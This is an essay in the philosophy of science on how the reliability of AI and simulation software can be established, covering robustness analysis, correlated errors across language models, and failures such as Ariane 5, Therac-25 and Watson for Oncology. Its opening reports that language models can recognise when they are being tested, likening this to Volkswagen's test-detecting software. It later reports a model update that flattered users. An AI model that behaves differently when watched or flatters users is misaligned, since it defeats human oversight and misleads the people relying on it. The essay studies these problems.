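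A more recent concern is that models may behave differently in tests. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models could distinguish test conversations from ordinary ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Developers have also seen models write in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. This matters a great deal if the test is meant to show whether a model follows rules when nobody is checking, but little if a question has one right answer and the model does its best in either setting.

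This problem can arise whether or not a model has intentions. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. The tests accurately measured the cars' emissions, but only under test conditions. Similarly, a model's good behavior in tests is evidence of good behavior in use only if no difference between the two situations affects what the model does. Evaluators can make tests more realistic and monitor models in ordinary use, but monitoring detects failures only after they happen.

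### Testing programs like drugs

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody fully understands. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors can rely on opaque programs for the same reason they can rely on many drugs: careful trials show that they work. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski develop this comparison into a reliabilist account that they consider compatible with Durán's.

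Ratti and Zuchowski point out that a series of drug trials establishes not only that a substance works, but also at what dose, for which patients, with which other treatments and for how long. Following Jonathan Kimmelman and London, they call this information an intervention ensemble. Without it, a molecule is not much of a treatment, because a doctor would not know how to use it.

They propose a similar "learning ensemble" for machine learning. It would record the conditions under which a model works, including its training data, equipment and intended users. It would also give measures of the model's performance, explain why they were chosen, and state what the model is for. A model meant to inform a doctor's decision, for example, may not be good enough to make it.

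This information supports two kinds of reliability. A model has ensemble-reliability if it works well under the recorded conditions. It has use-reliability in a new setting if people there can use the information to judge whether their conditions are similar enough. Even if Epic's figures were correct for the hospitals where the company obtained them, a hospital in Michigan would still have needed to know how its own patients and practices differed.

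Ratti and Zuchowski describe a Swedish trial of medical AI that randomly assigned 80,033 women to two forms of breast cancer screening. Two human readers examined the scans of one group, while a human reader supported by AI examined those of the other. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection, with much less work for staff in the AI group. The trial is strong evidence about AI-supported screening in that setting, but weaker evidence about the program by itself, because it compared two ways of organising the work and did not measure how often the program's outputs were right.

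The comparison with drugs also has limits. A drug's chemical composition stays the same after approval, but developers may update a program every few months, so a trial that takes years could end after the program it tested has been replaced. A new scanner can also suddenly change a program's inputs, which has no close parallel in the human body. Ratti and Zuchowski use the comparison as a source of methods and do not claim that drug trials can be copied exactly. Their list of conditions to record would be useful even for a program that changes too quickly for a long trial, though each update would need at least a shorter test to show that the recorded conditions and error rates still apply.

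## Robustness analysis

Validation compares a model with measurements, which do not exist for a future epidemic. For systems too complex for existing theories to predict with the required precision, Durán and Formanek recommend robustness analysis, which compares models with different structures.

Engineers who work on machine learning use "robust" in two other senses. They call a classifier robust if small changes to an input, such as slightly dimmer light in a photo, don't change its answer. They also call it robust if it stays accurate when the population of cases changes, such as when a hospital's program is used in another country. In both senses, one model is applied to different cases, whereas robustness analysis applies different models to the same case. A model can be robust in one sense but not another. For example, a broken classifier that calls every photo a cat is unaffected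 by small changes to the photo, but hardly any other model would agree with it.

### Levins's independent lies

The ecologist Richard Levins (1966) described the method in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. He thought a faithful model of several interacting species might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore have to simplify, which makes it hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from a simplification. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", because a result the models share is less likely to depend on any one model's simplifications.

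He also gave an example of a result that fails this test, the claim that species with a high growth rate have smaller average populations. It follows from the logistic equation, in which a population *x* grows at rate *r* towards a limit *K*:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*

In this equation, a high *r* also makes the population crash faster whenever it exceeds *K*. But if outside predators eat a fixed share *p* of the population, which adds the term −*px*, the population settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*). This level rises with *r*, so one plausible change to the model reverses the result. If *K* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.1, the population settles at 500 when *r* is 0.2 and at 800 when *r* is 0.5.

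### Weisberg's four steps

In *Robustness Analysis*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg (2005) turned Levins's idea into a four-step procedure. First, researchers look for a result that a varied set of models share, which he calls the robust property. Second, they look for the common structure that produces it. Together, these give a robust theorem of the form "other things being equal, if this structure is present, this property will occur". Third, researchers interpret the mathematics as a claim about real things. Fourth, they find out how much conditions can change before the structure no longer produces the property.

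His example is a model of predators and prey. The number of prey, *V*, grows at rate *r*, and the number of predators, *P*, shrinks at death rate *m*. Predators catch prey at a rate set by *a* and turn them into offspring at a rate set by *b*:

d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*

Both populations cycle endlessly around averages of *m*/(*ab*) for the prey and *r*/*a* for the predators. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*. The average number of prey therefore goes up, even though the pesticide kills them, because it also kills their predators.

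To check whether this depends on the model's simplicity, one can limit the prey's food so that at most *K* of them can survive. Suppose that *a* is 0.1, *b* is 0.5 and *K* is 100, and that the pesticide lowers *r* from 1 to 0.8 and raises *m* from 0.5 to 0.7. The average numbers, in thousands, are:

| Model | Prey before | Prey after | Predators before | Predators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 10 | 14 | 10 | 8 |
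| Limited food | 10 | 14 | 9 | 6.9 |

The endless cycles disappear when food is limited, so they are not robust, but the pesticide still helps the prey. Weisberg reports that it also helps them if predators can eat only so much. The common structure is that the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, while the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. The resulting theorem, the Volterra principle, is that a general pesticide increases the prey and reduces the predators in any such system, other things being equal.

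Durán and Formanek draw on Weisberg's later book (2013). They describe the search for a shared result and a shared structure, and the theorem that links them, but leave out the steps of interpreting the mathematics and testing its limits. They also stress that researchers should change a model's structure as well as its numerical settings, and that computers make it easy to produce many different models.

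### Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy

Durán and Formanek's example is *Comparing large-scale computational approaches to epidemic modeling* (Ajelli, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2010), which compares two simulations of a flu-like pandemic in Italy. One is an agent-based model, which represents each of about 57 million people separately and places them in households, schools and workplaces. The other, GLEaM, divides Italy into 39 areas around airports. It connects the areas using flight and commuting data, but treats people of the same age group within an area as interchangeable.

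Ajelli and colleagues simulated the same disease in both models. On average, people became infectious two days after infection and stayed infectious for three days, and a third had no symptoms. Both models also used the same *R*₀, the average number of people a typical case infects when nobody is immune. GLEaM simulated the pandemic's spread from Hanoi and supplied the agent-based model with the infected travellers who arrived in Italy.

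The epidemic most often peaked two to four days later in GLEaM than in the agent-based model. The models differed more about how many people would catch the disease:

| *R*₀ | Group | GLEaM | Agent-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Everyone | 36% | 26% |
| 1.5 | Aged 60 and over | 28% | 16% |
| 2.3 | Everyone | 56% | 49% |
| 2.3 | Aged 60 and over | 49% | 35% |

Ajelli and colleagues put the overall gap at 5–10%, meaning percentage points, and ten points is 5.7 million Italians. They had expected GLEaM to give the higher figures, because an infection usually reaches more people when everyone mixes evenly than when contacts cluster in households and workplaces. The gap was widest among people over 60, whose households and working habits differ most from those of other groups.

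### What the agreement supports

Durán and Formanek conclude that core structures in the two simulations "correspond very well to the actual timing of the epidemic". But there was no actual epidemic. Ajelli and colleagues simulated a hypothetical pandemic and wrote that a comparison with real data was not the object of their paper. The most that Durán and Formanek could claim is that the models show when such an epidemic would peak. That argument runs as follows:

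1. Two models that differ in how people mix give nearly the same date for the peak.
2. The features that the models share, such as the disease's properties and the arrival of cases from abroad, produce that date.
3. So, other things being equal, an epidemic with those features would peak at about that date.
4. A real epidemic would have those features, and nothing important would interfere.
5. Therefore a real epidemic would peak at about that date.

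The comparison provides some evidence for the first three statements, although it covers only two models, and none for the fourth. Suppose that *R*₀ is 1.9, but people actually stay infectious for four days instead of three. In a standard model with these stages, cases would at first double every 5.4 days instead of every 4.6. Both simulations would put the peak too early but still agree with each other.

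Some of the agreement also came from matching the models' *R*₀. Ajelli and colleagues calculated the agent-based model's *R*₀ from how fast its simulated epidemic grew, so giving the models the same *R*₀ must have made their early growth similar.

The disagreement is more useful to a health authority because it shows that the number of older patients depends heavily on how a model treats households. The authority should therefore find out how older people mix before ordering beds. Ajelli and colleagues suggest that the correct share infected lies between the two models' figures, because the gap narrows as *R*₀ rises. This doesn't follow, since an error in a shared assumption could make both figures too high. For example, neither simulation included measures to slow the epidemic, such as closing schools.

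### Orzack and Sober's objection

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, argued that agreement among models is not generally evidence about the world. As Weisberg presents their argument, if researchers know that at least one of the models is true, then a result that follows from all of them is true. If they know that all the models are false, or do not know whether any is true, they cannot infer from the agreement whether the result is true. But researchers use robustness analysis because all their models are simplifications and therefore, strictly speaking, false.

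*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023) explains why Orzack and Sober deny that models which agree on a result are independent, as two witnesses who have never met would be. Competing models of one phenomenon cannot be logically independent, because if one is true the others are false. They also share assumptions, so an agreed result may reflect "something common among the frameworks" and not the world.

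Levins (1993) replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that a model can be partly true. He divided each model into a core *C*, which all the models share, and a variable part *V*, which differs between them. If *C* implies a result *R* when combined with each of *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on, and these variable parts cover every possibility, then *C* alone implies *R*. Every model in the set may be false because of its variable part, but if the core is true, so is the result. Levins added that observation is still needed to choose the core and to test what follows from it.

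This is a good answer to the objection that robustness analysis is an attempt to do without observation. But in practice the variable parts never cover every possibility, and Levins claims only that confidence should grow as they cover more of the plausible ones. Italians do not mix exactly as either simulation assumes, so we have to judge whether a third, more accurate account of how they mix would give the same date for the peak.

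Weisberg's reply concerns the step from mathematics to the world. Biologists have evidence from past work that equations of a certain kind can represent populations. He calls this low-level confirmation, and it supports a conditional claim, such as the Volterra principle, before anyone has tested it. On his account, robustness analysis identifies the theorem but does not confirm it. Anyone applying the theorem to a real lake must still show that the lake has the common structure and that nothing overrides it. Weisberg therefore defends the third statement in the argument about Italy and agrees that the fourth needs separate support.

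He is less cautious when he says that if a sufficiently varied set of models all have a structure, the real phenomenon very likely has a corresponding one. Durán and Formanek go further, saying that a property which appears across such models is very likely to appear in the world. But modellers usually include a structure because they already believe it is real, so its presence in every model may show only that the modellers share that belief.

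Researchers may also select models because they agree. According to Houkes and colleagues, Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman found in 2008 that the Volterra principle also holds in models that represent each animal separately. Houkes and Vaesen objected that one such model did not display the principle and had been set aside for a more sophisticated one. If researchers treat disagreement as a sign that a model needs more work, the eventual agreement among their models is weak evidence.

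Other philosophers rate agreement among models more highly. Dethier argues in *The Unity of Robustness* that it can confirm a result in the same way as agreement among experiments. The comparison is fair, since experiments can share faults too, as when two laboratories use thermometers with the same manufacturing defect. On Jonah Schupbach's 2018 account, which Houkes and colleagues describe, varying a model is useful if it rules out a rival explanation of the result. The Italian comparison makes it unlikely that GLEaM's date for the peak came from its assumption of even mixing. A reliabilist would still have to check for other sources of unreliability, such as a mistake about how long people stay infectious.

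### Retrained networks and ensembles

Suppose a hospital trains a network ten times to detect cancer, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the training scans. If all ten versions give the same answer about a scan, that answer did not depend on a lucky seed. This matters because a lucky seed can noticeably raise a network's score, as Roth's experiment on leakage showed.

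In Levins's terms, however, the seed is the only variable part, and the scans, labels and design belong to the core. If a laboratory wrongly labelled one type of tumour as harmless, all ten networks will probably reproduce the mistake. Weisberg's second step is also hard to carry out, because researchers often cannot say which shared feature of the networks produced the answer.

An ensemble combines the answers of several models, often by majority vote. If three models are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same errors. Even models from different companies may make many of the same errors, because those companies may have trained them on much of the same text.

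### How often language models make the same errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. They used two public collections of model answers. Among the 71 models in one collection, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models in the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

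Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

These figures do not show that overlapping data caused the errors. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who had studied separately would choose the same wrong answer more often than by chance. The answer key may also contain mistakes, in which case two models that both answered correctly would be counted as sharing an error. This would happen most often with accurate models. Neither explanation makes agreement any safer to rely on when the tempting answer is wrong.

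Shared errors also affect validation when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

The models in that study are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. At least one of the 15 models tested was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a lawyer without the answer key could not tell which one to believe.

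Shared errors can look more or less serious depending on what is counted. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) asks each model every question five times and compares all the pairs of answers. It takes the pairs in which at least one model was wrong and measures the share in which both gave the same wrong answer, whereas Kim and colleagues consider only cases in which both models were wrong.

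Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 four-option questions wrong. Both are wrong on ten of the questions, and on eight of those they give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' measure gives 80% (8 of the 10 questions both models got wrong), while the broader one gives 27% (8 of the 30 that at least one got wrong). Someone who accepts an answer only when both models give it would accept 78 answers, eight of them (about 10%) wrong. That is about half the error rate of either model alone, so the agreement provides some support. But if the models had erred independently and chosen evenly among the wrong options, only about 2% of the agreed answers would have been wrong.

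### Deliberate attacks

All these figures come from ordinary questions, which don't reliably predict how a system will perform under deliberate attack. Schmidt and Blatt, citing Pawlowski and Barman (2025), say that securing reliability against such attacks may require an expanded, ongoing robustness analysis.

When an algorithm may be attacked, robustness analysis has to be wider, because researchers normally vary the assumptions they find plausible and an attacker can choose cases that nobody considered. Stability under small changes of input also becomes important, and the worst inputs matter more than typical ones. The analysis also has to continue, because an attacker who learns that developers have fixed one weakness can look for another, whereas a weather system does not change in response to a forecaster's tests.

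Agreement between models is weaker evidence of reliability when the models share errors. If a hospital uses a second model to check the first, an input that causes an error in one may cause the same error in the other. The hospital should therefore test both models on the same difficult inputs before it relies on their agreement.

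## The history of successful and failed implementations

Durán and Formanek count the history of (un)successful implementations, a record of the techniques and components used in a program, as a source of reliability. For example, a hospital may be considering a program so new that nobody has compared its predictions with what happened to patients. The hospital may still know that the developers used a network design that works well on other kinds of scan, a standard library for the arithmetic, and a training method that thousands of teams have tried before. The program's own record of right and wrong outputs belongs under validation.

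### Techniques with a life of their own

The idea comes from the philosophy of experiment. Ian Hacking wrote that experiments have a life of their own, because scientists keep adapting and rebuilding their procedures and instruments, and trust them more as they use them. Winsberg (2003) argued in *Simulated Experiments* that the same is true of the techniques for building simulations.

His main example is a way of simulating gas flows that contain shock waves. Shocks are too thin for any practical grid to show, and the theory of fluids does not specify how a program should handle them. John von Neumann and Robert Richtmyer exaggerated the gas's viscosity until the shock spread over a few cells of the grid. The piecewise parabolic method, one of several later improvements, builds the flow out of pieces whose values can jump from one to the next. Researchers have used it to simulate everything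 from laboratory experiments to exploding stars. They trust it partly because it has worked so often, since the theory alone could not show that it is reliable.

Winsberg wrote that such techniques carry "their own history of prior successes and accomplishments". Durán and Formanek misquote him as writing "(un)successes", but the change improves the idea, because a list of successes alone cannot show how often a technique works.

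What counts as a success also matters. Winsberg includes correct predictions, working machines, and results that fit researchers' physical intuitions, but a correct prediction is much better evidence than a fit with intuition. According to *Did Hacking Convert?*, Hacking thought that laboratory sciences become stable because theories and equipment vindicate each other. A technique could become well established in this way without being accurate.

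### What the record supports

The inference from a technique's history to a new system runs roughly as follows:

1. A technique worked well in earlier systems.
2. The new system uses it in a relevantly similar way.
3. Therefore the new system gains some credit.

The credit is limited because a system can fail in any of its parts. If a program has ten components that each work in 99% of cases, and any one failure spoils the output, the program will be right only about 90% of the time if the failures are independent. Components that work well individually can also work badly together.

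Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation that involves a network. Developers might connect the network as a ring in one prototype and as a star in another, compare their performance, and add the result to a body of experience that later developers can draw on. Comparing the prototypes tests the present system, and developers rely on history only when they later use such results.

Durán also gives the example of BenevolentAI, the system that proposed baricitinib for COVID-19. He says it uses best-first search, which explores a graph by always extending the path that currently looks most promising, and that the method's past success helps justify the system's outputs. But a search method can only find the highest-scoring paths. Whether a high-scoring drug helps patients depends on the data and the scoring rule, which the history of best-first search does not cover.

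The history is also less favourable than he suggests. In the preprint of his chapter, he cites as support a 2018 paper by Marwin Segler and colleagues on planning chemical syntheses, but in that paper a different search method outperformed best-first search.

Durán expects good practices to endure and bad ones to die out, which would make survival a sign of quality. However, he lists ease of implementation among the successes that help a practice survive. A method may therefore last because it is easy to use, even if a harder one gives more accurate results.

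### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The software ran in the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. One routine aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

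The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number never came close to the limit. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large to store. The backup unit shut down, and a fraction of a second later the active unit, which ran the same software, did too. The main computer then treated an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

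The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables that might cause the error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they believed physical limits or a large safety margin made protection unnecessary. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. In 1992 they decided to replace the real unit with a simulated one in tests of the whole system, partly because they already considered the unit fully qualified.

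The code was practically the same, so the first premise of the inference was true, but the second was false because the code received different inputs. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed the problem, since none of them would have brought the number near its limit. To find the problem, someone had to know that the code relied on a limit and compare that limit with the new rocket's trajectory.

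Durán thinks formal verification would have caught the fault. It might have, if it had required someone to state and check the range of velocities, but a proof based on Ariane 4's velocities would have missed it. He also describes the failure as statistically insignificant, because the unit had worked on every Ariane 4 flight and in every Ariane 5 test. But when investigators ran the software with the real Ariane 5 trajectory, it failed in the same way. The error was close to certain on that trajectory, so the failure is a poor example of a rare but grave error in a reliable system.

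### Therac-25

Between 1985 and 1987, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Durán uses the case to show that failures teach programmers what to avoid. He blames inadequate testing, cryptic error messages and the lack of safety mechanisms to back up the software.

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, show that the manufacturer, AECL, had also relied on the software's history. AECL had reused routines from its earlier machines, and its 1983 safety analysis left out any remaining software errors on the assumption that extensive testing, including use in the field, had reduced them.

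One of the Therac-25's errors occurred when an operator entered a treatment, went back to change the beam's type or energy, and finished within about eight seconds. The machine could miss the change while it was still setting its magnets. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same error. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use a Therac-20 made many corrections as they typed, and the machine's fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week. After the Therac-25 accidents, a physicist there traced the trips to this error. Nobody had been hurt, because the Therac-20 had separate circuits that stopped the beam from turning on.

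AECL decided not to duplicate all of the Therac-20's hardware protections in the Therac-25. The Therac-20's good safety record depended on its software and circuits together, so it was little evidence that the software was safe by itself. Leveson and Turner write that safety is a quality of the system in which people use the software.

The Therac-25 accidents changed some practices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required hardware safeguards on the machine, improved its system for reporting accidents and extended its guidelines to software. From 1990, US law required hospitals, not just manufacturers and importers, to report incidents.

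Durán goes further and says that competent programmers typically avoid past failures. Leveson (2017), looking back after thirty years in *The Therac-25*, was much less optimistic. She found that overconfidence in reused software was still rampant, that engineers still replaced hardware safety devices with software, and that similar radiation accidents kept happening. This is one experienced investigator's judgement rather than a count of how often programmers repeat old mistakes, but it is a good reason to doubt that developers of later systems will avoid repeating a famous failure. They have to recognise that their system resembles the one that failed, which is difficult if they remember the accident only as a bug in old code.

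### Watson for Oncology and local reliability

A whole program, like a single technique, can work in one setting and fail in another. Durán's example of this local reliability is IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose performance in the United States he contrasts with its performance in South Korea and Denmark. Doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York had helped train the system.

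Durán himself cites two investigations by Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz for the health news site STAT, and they do not support the claim that the system succeeded in the United States. In 2017 they reported that IBM had not run clinical trials of the system's effectiveness or let outside scientists critically review it. In 2018 they described internal IBM documents that recorded unsafe and incorrect recommendations. A doctor at a Florida hospital had told the company that the hospital could not use the product for most cases.

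For the low agreement abroad, Durán cites a paper about patients' views of Watson. Concordance studies, which compare the system's recommendations with those of local doctors, are better evidence:

- In India, S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found 93% agreement in 638 cases of breast cancer, after the local doctors had reviewed the cases of disagreement a second time.
- In South Korea, Won-Suk Lee and colleagues (2018) found that Watson's first choice matched the doctors' in about half of colon cancer cases.
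- In China, Na Zhou and colleagues (2019) found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer but only 12% for stomach cancer.
- In Denmark, according to STAT, one hospital dropped the system after its doctors agreed with it in only about a third of cases.

These studies did not all measure agreement in the same way, but the Chinese figures alone show that results can differ as much between cancers as between countries. Anyone claiming local reliability therefore has to specify the kind of case as well as the place.

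Watson learned from the preferences of doctors in New York, so their agreement with it would mostly show that the training had worked. Doctors elsewhere could disagree with it without anyone being wrong. Doctors in East Asia often treat stomach cancer with S-1, a drug not approved in the United States, so the best available treatment can depend on the country. The same recommendation could therefore be right in New York and wrong in Beijing, which is what local reliability requires.

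Durán's general claim is plausible, but Watson is a weak example of it, because nobody had shown that the system was reliable in the United States either. Watson better illustrates how a history of success can mislead. It became famous by winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but success at trivia questions, which have known answers, is very weak evidence that a system can choose treatments for cancer.

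### Failures that nobody reports

A technique's history is useful only if people record its failures. Suppose developers have used a technique in 100 systems and it worked in 60. If they publish 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, the public record will contain 54 successes and eight failures, and the technique will seem to work 87% of the time instead of 60%.

The Therac-25 accidents show how software failures can go unreported. The first patient the machine injured, in Georgia in 1985, sued the manufacturer that year, but the FDA apparently did not hear of the accident until after two later ones in Texas. Other hospitals with the machine did not know about it either. A US government study at the time found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving medical devices in hospitals. A failure that harms nobody, such as a blown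 fuse on a Therac-20, may never be recognized as a software failure.

Better records are possible. Leveson and Turner describe a US Air Force rule requiring contractors who build space systems to report earlier failures and accidents, including those of other systems with similar hardware, and what they did to prevent a repetition. They considered the full programme impractical for commercial products, but suggested that governments could require manufacturers to give users similar information. If every manufacturer had to do so, none would lose customers just for disclosing its failures.

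### New versions with short histories

Even a complete record of a system's performance may not apply after the system is updated. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the problem. Results from its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery.

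The previous version's record and the favourable results of the separate changes were therefore both poor guides to the new version's reliability. Reliability can also change while a version's name stays the same. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that faults in how it ran its Claude models had made some of their answers worse for several weeks, although the models themselves had not changed.

The generality problem also applies to techniques, even if they change more slowly than the models that use them. Most language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 with a long record. That record includes bad models as well as good ones, so it is weak evidence about any particular model. The record of a single version, with its specific training data and settings, is more relevant but may be only a few weeks long.

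A hospital could keep using an old version to preserve that version's track record, but it would also keep the known faults. It could instead rerun its old tests on each new version, which helps only if the tests measure the behaviour that has changed.

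## Endorsement by experts and acceptance by a community

Expert knowledge is the last of the four sources of reliability that Durán and Formanek list. Experts build knowledge into an algorithm when they choose its assumptions and data. They also judge whether its outputs fall within the range they expect, and vouch for it to people who cannot judge it themselves. Building knowledge in can make a simulation more reliable even if nobody outside the team hears of it, while vouching gives other people a reason to rely on the simulation without changing it.

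### Who counts as an expert

Durán and Formanek adopt the "realist" theory of expertise developed by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, which treats expertise as something people actually possess. People acquire it by joining a group of experts and absorbing its practices, and they can lose it by spending time away. Collins and Evans reject the theory that being an expert is a matter of one's relations with other experts. They complain that the standard theories offer no way to identify experts or to choose between those who disagree.

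Durán and Formanek loosen this account by not requiring strict participation in the group. They consider a mathematician who knows the theory behind a simulation but nothing about its code to be as much an expert in the simulation as a programmer who knows the code but little of the theory. Many teams are like this, but neither expert can vouch for the whole simulation. The mathematician can say that the equations suit the disease, and the programmer can say that the code solves them. Durán sees an advantage in dividing the work, since one member may notice what another overlooks, but that depends on their looking at the same things. The partners who built Ariane 5 had many experts, yet they jointly agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of a specification.

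A reliabilist will want to know how often the experts are right, because learning a group's practices, as astrologers do, does not make a person's judgements true. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop trustworthy intuitions only if their subject is regular enough to learn and they get long practice with good feedback. A radiologist who finds out what each biopsy showed meets this condition better than one who never hears what happened to the patients.

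### Building knowledge into an algorithm

What experts build into a program depends on how they understand its task. Durán gives the example of health. One definition compares a person's measurements with statistical norms, which is fairly easy to program. But a community that considers blood transfusions harmful may regard anyone who has had one as unhealthy. Once developers have coded a single definition, the program applies it to everybody. Doctors could then endorse the program for comparing patients with biological norms while some patients rejected it for assessing health, even if both groups agreed about how often it was right by each standard.

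Durán also stresses that choosing a model's settings takes skill. He cites a 2018 paper by Jan van Rijn and Frank Hutter as showing that deep-learning models perform differently depending on how different researchers choose the settings. But van Rijn and Hutter studied other kinds of model, and they compared settings rather than researchers. They used stored results from many datasets to find which settings matter most and which values usually work well. Programs that choose settings automatically can use such findings, which would leave less of this work to experts.

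### Judging whether an output looks right

According to Durán and Formanek, scientists generally believe simulation results because they fall within an expected range. Their example is the two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, whose developers described the 5–10% gap between them as "expected". But that expectation was about how far the two models would differ. It set no range for the number of people a real epidemic would infect, so nobody could have used it to accept or reject either model's figure.

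When experts do have a range in mind, checking outputs against it usually helps, but it also leads them to reject some correct outputs. Suppose a program gives 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct. Experts reject 60 that surprise them, of which 40 are errors and 20 are correct. Of the 940 outputs they accept, 880 are correct, so the share of correct outputs rises from 90% to 93.6%. But 60 errors remain because they looked plausible, like the slightly wrong epidemic forecast from the program with a coding mistake, and the experts have discarded 20 correct outputs they could have learned from.

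Durán discusses a case in which experts were right to object. Rich Caruana and colleagues described models, trained on hospital records, that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without it. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated the patients with asthma so intensively that more of them survived. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept the risk low.

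In Durán's view, the case shows that technical and scientific indicators are not enough without social assessment. A simpler explanation is that the models predicted how patients would do with their usual care, whereas the doctors needed to know how patients would do without it. A validation study of outcomes without that care would have exposed the fault, although it took medical knowledge to see that the two predictions differed.

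Experts' expectations can also delay a discovery, but experts lose much less if they investigate a surprising output than if they delete it. In the early 1980s, NASA's software flagged correct satellite readings of very low ozone over Antarctica as possible errors. NASA's scientists were still checking them when Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, who had measured ozone from the ground, announced the ozone hole in 1985. Because NASA had kept the flagged readings, its scientists could soon confirm and map the hole.

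### A weak source, except in climate science

Durán and Formanek rank expert knowledge as a weak source of reliability for most simulations, and they concede in a footnote that experts cause many errors. They make an exception for climate science, where they think expert knowledge matters more than validation because data are scarce. They deny that this means accepting lower standards of verification and validation.

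The exception needs a better defence, because scarce data also gives experts less feedback to learn from. Climate scientists deserve trust because they can draw on well-tested physics, records of past climates and daily experience with weather models, which are sources of evidence in their own right.

Validating climate models is also less difficult than Durán and Formanek suggest. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what had happened since. Ten were consistent with the observations, and 14 were after the researchers corrected for wrong assumptions about greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, which mostly don't come from the climate model itself. This is good evidence for projections of global temperature, but much weaker evidence for projections of rainfall in a single region, where scientists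 still have to rely more on expert judgement.

### When a second endorsement adds evidence

A hospital manager who cannot judge a program might count the experts who approve it. Goldman examined this strategy in a 2001 paper, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement provides no evidence beyond the guru's opinion, however many followers there are.

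Goldman expressed the point using probabilities. Let *H* be the claim that a program is reliable, and suppose that one expert has approved it. A second expert's approval is further evidence for *H* only if

P(second approves | first approves and *H*) > P(second approves | first approves and not-*H*)

The second expert need not be fully independent and may even have read the first expert's report. If the second expert just follows the first, both probabilities are 1, so the condition fails.

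If a follower chose a guru after carefully checking the guru's past claims, the follower's agreement is some evidence that the guru is worth listening to. A manager who already knows the guru's record would learn nothing from the agreement.

It is often hard to tell how much experts depend on one another, since specialists at ten hospitals may all have read the same trial. Goldman therefore also recommended looking at experts' track records and interests. By that standard, the New York doctors who had helped train Watson for Oncology were unreliable sources on its quality, however much they knew about cancer.

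### Koskinen's networks of trust

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, raises a more basic problem about relying on experts. She starts from a view she considers widely accepted, that modern science is impossible without trust between scientists. Trust here is more than reliance. A rope can let a climber down, but only a person can betray someone, because only a person can be responsible for what they do. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

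1. Scientists depend on work by others that they cannot check for themselves.
2. This is acceptable only if they have good grounds to trust somebody who can take responsibility for the work.
3. With an ordinary instrument, somebody understands how it works and can take responsibility for it.
4. Nobody can fully understand an essentially opaque AI system, so nobody can take full responsibility for it.
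5. Scientists who depend on such a system therefore have nobody suitable to trust.

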